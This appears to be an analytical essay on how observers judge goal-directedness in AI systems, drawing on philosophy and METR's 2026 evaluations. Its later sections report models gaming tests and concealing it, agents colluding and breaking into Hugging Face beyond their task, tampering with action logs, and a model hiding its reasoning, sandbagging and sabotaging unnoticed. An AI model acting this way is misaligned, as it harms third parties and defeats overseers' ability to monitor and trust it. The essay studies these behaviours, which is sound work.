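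Searching for the goal that best fits the behaviour creates the opposite problem, because almost any behaviour fits some goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that acts predictably is perfectly directed towards its own actions. If System B always pulled its left lever, it would still score zero for payouts but a full bit for the goal of pulling left. Similarly, a language model would score high on the goal of writing exactly the text it writes, which is uninformative. They therefore define goals in terms of what happens in the world and leave out the system's own actions. The score can still be too low if nobody thinks of the outcome the system is aiming for, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none.

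Yudkowsky argues that a goal is worth assuming only if it lets us predict more bits of a system's behaviour than we need to describe the goal. For any sequence of 30 coin tosses, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would be credited with 30 bits of optimisation power. But describing that goal also takes 30 bits, so we gain nothing by supposing that the mind exists. In practice, a researcher could infer the goal from half of a system's choices and calculate its optimisation power from the other half.

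*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott's definition and concludes that goal-directedness has no objective measure. It recommends instead studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The conclusion may be right if "objective" means free of any assumption about goals. But researchers who agree on a goal, a set of options and a baseline will calculate the same score for System A, which is enough for an experiment whose design specifies the goal.

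### Where the system ends

Whether a system seems goal-directed also depends on what the observer counts as part of it. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) explains this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all of them are on the left.

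If we look only at the gas, it seems to have the goal of shrinking into the left chamber, because it ends up there wherever the molecules start. Samengo describes goal-directed behaviour in physical terms as many starting points leading to a few end points, which reduces uncertainty about the system's state. With 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, the uncertainty about which chamber each is in falls from 100 bits to zero. But the demon has recorded where each molecule came from. If we count the demon and its memory as part of the system, that information is still there, so the uncertainty hasn't fallen and the apparent goal disappears, even though the gas itself hasn't changed.

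Whether an AI agent is persistent can similarly depend on what we count as the agent. Suppose a language model gives up whenever its tower falls, and a simple program restarts it until the tower stands. The model and the program together are persistent, even though the model alone isn't. Everitt and colleagues tested models without elaborate software around them, and the same models might score differently with it.

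Although goal-directedness depends on the frame, some frames are better than others. Samengo thinks that observers attribute purposes because doing so is an efficient way to make predictions, and some attributions predict badly. If the demon stopped working on weekends, an observer who thought the gas had a goal of shrinking would make wrong predictions on those days and would have to look for a cause outside the gas. Similarly, to conclude that a car steers itself, an observer would need to see it reach the same place from different starting points and in different traffic, not just complete one journey. A researcher can therefore state the frame, test how well it predicts, and compare systems within it.

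The frame also includes what the observer knows. Orseau and colleagues say that the probability an observer gives to something being an agent should depend on her background knowledge and computing power. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to treat human beings as agents. This suggests that two people could watch the same robot, reason equally well and still disagree about whether it is an agent. An experimenter could test this by teaching half of the participants the robot's mechanical rules before they rate it.

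### The same behaviour from different wiring

Two systems can behave equally well and still work differently inside. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simple artificial creatures, called animats, that evolved in a computer simulation to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each had a controller with at most eight elements, including its sensors and motors. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had produced animats that performed the task perfectly.

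In 6 of those 13 controllers, some of the elements fed signals back to one another, while in the others, signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors. A score based on which blocks the animats caught would be the same for both kinds, and so would a description of their goal. But Albantakis argues that only the controllers with feedback contain a unified entity, separate from its surroundings, that could meet one of the conditions for having goals of its own. The argument relies on integrated information theory, which measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another and gives a one-way chain a score of zero. Albantakis claims only that the one-way controllers lack something that intentions would require, not that the animats with feedback have intentions.

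Anyone who rejects the theory can reject this conclusion. Dennett, for instance, would say that the intentional stance works equally well for both animats and that there is no further fact that depends on their wiring. Behaviour may also be evidence about the wiring, since animats evolved more integrated controllers when the task was harder and needed more memory. Albantakis notes, however, that a one-way controller with enough elements could in principle do any task.

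The objection is much stronger against claims that a machine really has goals than against claims about what people see in it. Albantakis thinks both kinds of animat look intentional to us because of something about us. If so, viewers who saw only the falling blocks should attribute the same agency to both, and the behavioural measures would be the right ones to predict their judgements.

Researchers in the 2026 study of language model agents use activation probes, which are simple programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. They check for information relevant to the goal before and after the model reasons about its task. This avoids relying on behaviour alone, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that such methods still need some way to decide which internal states count as goals.

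Albantakis also cautions that a network may contain information that researchers can read but the network never uses. A probe might find the position of the cheese in a simulated mouse's network activity even if the mouse always turned left. Researchers could test whether the mouse uses this information by changing that part of the activity to encode cheese on the other side and seeing whether the mouse then turns the other way.

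## How METR judged AI agents in 2026: scores and motives

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published one report in 2026 about a model's score and another about the motives of a group of agents. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022. METR was assessing the systems themselves, so its reports can't show what makes people see agency. They do show how much an observer can learn about a real AI agent from its performance, and how much from evidence of what it was trying to do.

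### One model, three scores

METR's best-known score is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, so the model might finish those tasks in ten minutes.

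The horizon compares a model with people who have relevant expertise, so a model with a horizon of a few minutes could already outperform an observer who can't program.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

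METR calculated the horizon in three ways, and got very different results.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about a model this capable.

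A made-up example shows how the same behaviour can produce three horizons. Suppose a model tries 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves 6 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails the other 4. We can estimate its horizon from a simple curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + human time ÷ horizon)

The model's horizon is the human completion time at which it has a one-half chance of succeeding at a task. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds in 6 tasks out of 20, and its horizon is about 7 hours. If we exclude the tasks where it cheated, it succeeds in 6 out of 10, and the horizon is 24 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds in 16 out of 20, and the horizon is 64 hours.

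Which figure is right depends on what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. If it would have failed all ten of those tasks, 7 hours is right. If it would have solved four of them, its true success rate is 50 per cent and its horizon is 16 hours. Leaving out the cheating means assuming the model would have done as well on those ten tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. A researcher could find out by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again.

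How GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals also depends on the scoring rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a score of 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, it would be far ahead of Opus. METR relied on other evidence, benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones.

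A performance score therefore depends on first deciding what counts as doing the task. In the maze experiments, everyone could agree that the mouse had found the food, but with a programming task, someone has to decide whether the goal is software that works or software that passes the automated check.

That decision becomes harder when no program can check the answer. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether observers feel outperformed by a model might therefore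 depend on whether they watched it code or design a test.

### What cheating says about goals

METR usually scores a cheating attempt as a failure, the same as giving up. But the two are very different as evidence of a goal, because a model that can't write the program and then looks for the hidden answer has tried a second way to pass. According to the intention account, this persistence should make the model seem more of an agent, even though it scores zero.

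The model's goal would be to get a passing mark, though, rather than to write the working program METR asked for. A formal measure would give the model a high score for the first goal and a low score for the second.

One exploit doesn't show even that a model has the goal of passing the test. Training might have rewarded a particular trick so often that the model now repeats it whenever it sees a test. The evidence would be stronger if the model invented a different method each time a researcher blocked the last one, and stopped cheating when it could pass honestly. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If one added sentence stopped the cheating altogether, the goal would seem much weaker.

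METR didn't try to settle these questions in June. It concentrated on capability, which it considered a more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for now. But it noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour as well as cheating.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased system that OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent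 internal model", and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what had happened. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer, and within hours of setting up the main message board they had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They could have submitted those answers and passed, but instead they spent days on elaborate projects and attacked another company.

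METR found the explanation for the delay in the agents' written reasoning. The agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each answer, but OpenAI hadn't included that check. An observer who knew only that the agents wanted to pass would have predicted that they would submit their answers at once. The delay makes sense once the observer also knows about their false belief. METR was in effect taking Dennett's intentional stance, and the agents' mistake made it more informative, because a correct belief would have led them to do something much simpler.

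METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs containing clues. They also had little reason to steal solutions, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they could produce the answers themselves.

The researchers also had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each agent gave. Interest in the scorer appeared in 97 transcripts, interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, interest in gaining useful access or credentials more generally in 66, and interest in helping other agents in 21. When the AI systems had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for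 about 30 per cent.

Some agents also risked their own tasks for the shared project by running experiments that would give the others information about the scorer. This is good evidence that they had a goal beyond their own score, although the risk was often small because many of them had little time left and some thought they had already spoiled their chances. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Their helpfulness may have been a trained habit, though a trained habit can still direct behaviour towards a goal.

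Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but very few stopped for that reason. One that continued wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." We learn more from this than from the break-in alone, because the agent had considered a reason to stop and decided to continue anyway, as the chairman did when he went ahead with a harmful programme.

METR reports that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period it studied. The investigation therefore found strong evidence of a goal that the agents failed to reach. But they broke into Hugging Face with considerable skill, did harm and surprised almost everyone. A member of the public who read about the incident and saw agency in it could have been responding to any of these, as Kasparov could have been with Deep Blue.

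### How confident METR was

METR called its answers preliminary. It hadn't had time to check the 100 classifications carefully, and it thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Its counts support this, since at least 86 of the 100 agents showed both (97 showed one and 89 the other). Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting.

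The sample is also limited to agents that joined in a single hour on 11 July, after others had found a way in. The agents that began looking for access two days earlier may have had different reasons. The 97 agents are also not independent sources of evidence, since nearly all ran on the same model and read the same messages. Dozens could have repeated the idea that Hugging Face might have clues about the scorer after reading it in one message.

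The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious code change in harmless-sounding terms, and the AI reader failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't notice any cases of its AI readers lying, but couldn't rule it out.

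The records weren't completely reliable either, because agents had altered the record of their actions in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. The alterations METR found were all small tests and easy to spot, but it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR didn't think the redactions hid anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

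An experiment could test the reported motive better than more reading could. In a sealed simulation, researchers could tell half of the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If agents attack to learn about the scorer, the agents who were told this should submit their answers and stop. If they want other agents' solutions for some further purpose, the information should make little difference. METR couldn't run this experiment with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigations into whether agents would do something worse in other circumstances, but that question was outside the scope of this investigation.

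### Written reasoning as evidence

A chain of thought can reveal an agent's aim before the agent achieves anything, which makes it very useful for judging intention. But the model produces this text, and the text may leave out what drives the model's behaviour.

The agents were probably more candid in the Hugging Face transcripts than in most. They tried hard to disguise their actions but made no effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it. OpenAI also tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. Punishing them for writing about cheating might teach them to cheat without writing about it.

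An agent's reasoning can also suggest feelings it may not have. One agent, deciding whether to sacrifice its own run, wrote that it was doing an "emotional check", and others greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" Models learn from human writing, so such phrases may only reflect how people would describe the situation. The agent's decision to sacrifice its run is better evidence of a goal than the words it used.

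In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast gives Astra's score for this kind of control as 60.9 per cent, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

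Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, so it shows what Astra can do but not how often it would do it unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

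However, the number of flags depends on how much misbehaviour there is and how much of it the monitors catch:

flags = misbehaviour × share that the monitors catch

Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, and monitors catch 80 cases for one and 40 for the other. The second model gets half as many flags, although it behaves no better. OpenAI didn't report that this had happened, and monitors can use a model's actions as well as its reasoning. But when reasoning becomes harder to read, fewer flags are weaker evidence of better aims.

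METR had anticipated this problem in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might worry *more* if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis of hidden aims hard to refute, because both good and bad behaviour can seem to support it. Researchers would need to measure separately how much misbehaviour the monitors miss, for example by planting known cases and counting how many the monitors find.

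In a February 2026 progress report, METR describes giving an agent a second task and using another model to detect this. The detection rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. An observer who infers a weak agent's intentions well may therefore do worse with a strong one.

Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, and that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend it until people couldn't read models' reasoning at all. Outside evaluators may also have no reasoning to read. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims about the risk from its models' aims using only the company's internal report.

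### Two detection errors

An evaluator who has to decide which AI systems act on aims of their own can use a performance test or an intention test, and the two will produce different errors.

A performance test misses a weak system with persistent aims. An agent that kept trying to copy itself to another computer, but always got the address wrong, would score zero, the same as if it had never tried. Similarly, an agent with an impossible ExploitGym task would fail whether it worked honestly for a week or did nothing. The test also flags strong tools without such aims. A route planner can compare thousands of roads faster than any driver, but that gives us no reason to think it has aims of its own. Lowering the pass mark would catch more of the weak agents, but it would also flag more tools.

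An intention test can recognize agency in the failing agent and rule it out in the route planner, but it depends on traces such as plans, messages and repeated attempts. It misses a system whose aims don't appear in its records, and it can wrongly attribute agency to one that only writes as if it had aims. METR had unusually rich traces from the Hugging Face agents and still had trouble separating two motives. It would have had far less evidence if the agents had written nothing down.

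Checking both an agent's scores and its reasoning helps, but both can mislead at the same time. A system that deliberately does badly will look weak on a performance test, and evaluators may need to read its reasoning to discover that it wasn't trying. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of the reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't holding back. If a model can underperform on purpose without revealing this in its reasoning, as Astra did when OpenAI pushed it to, it can appear both less capable and less purposeful than it is.
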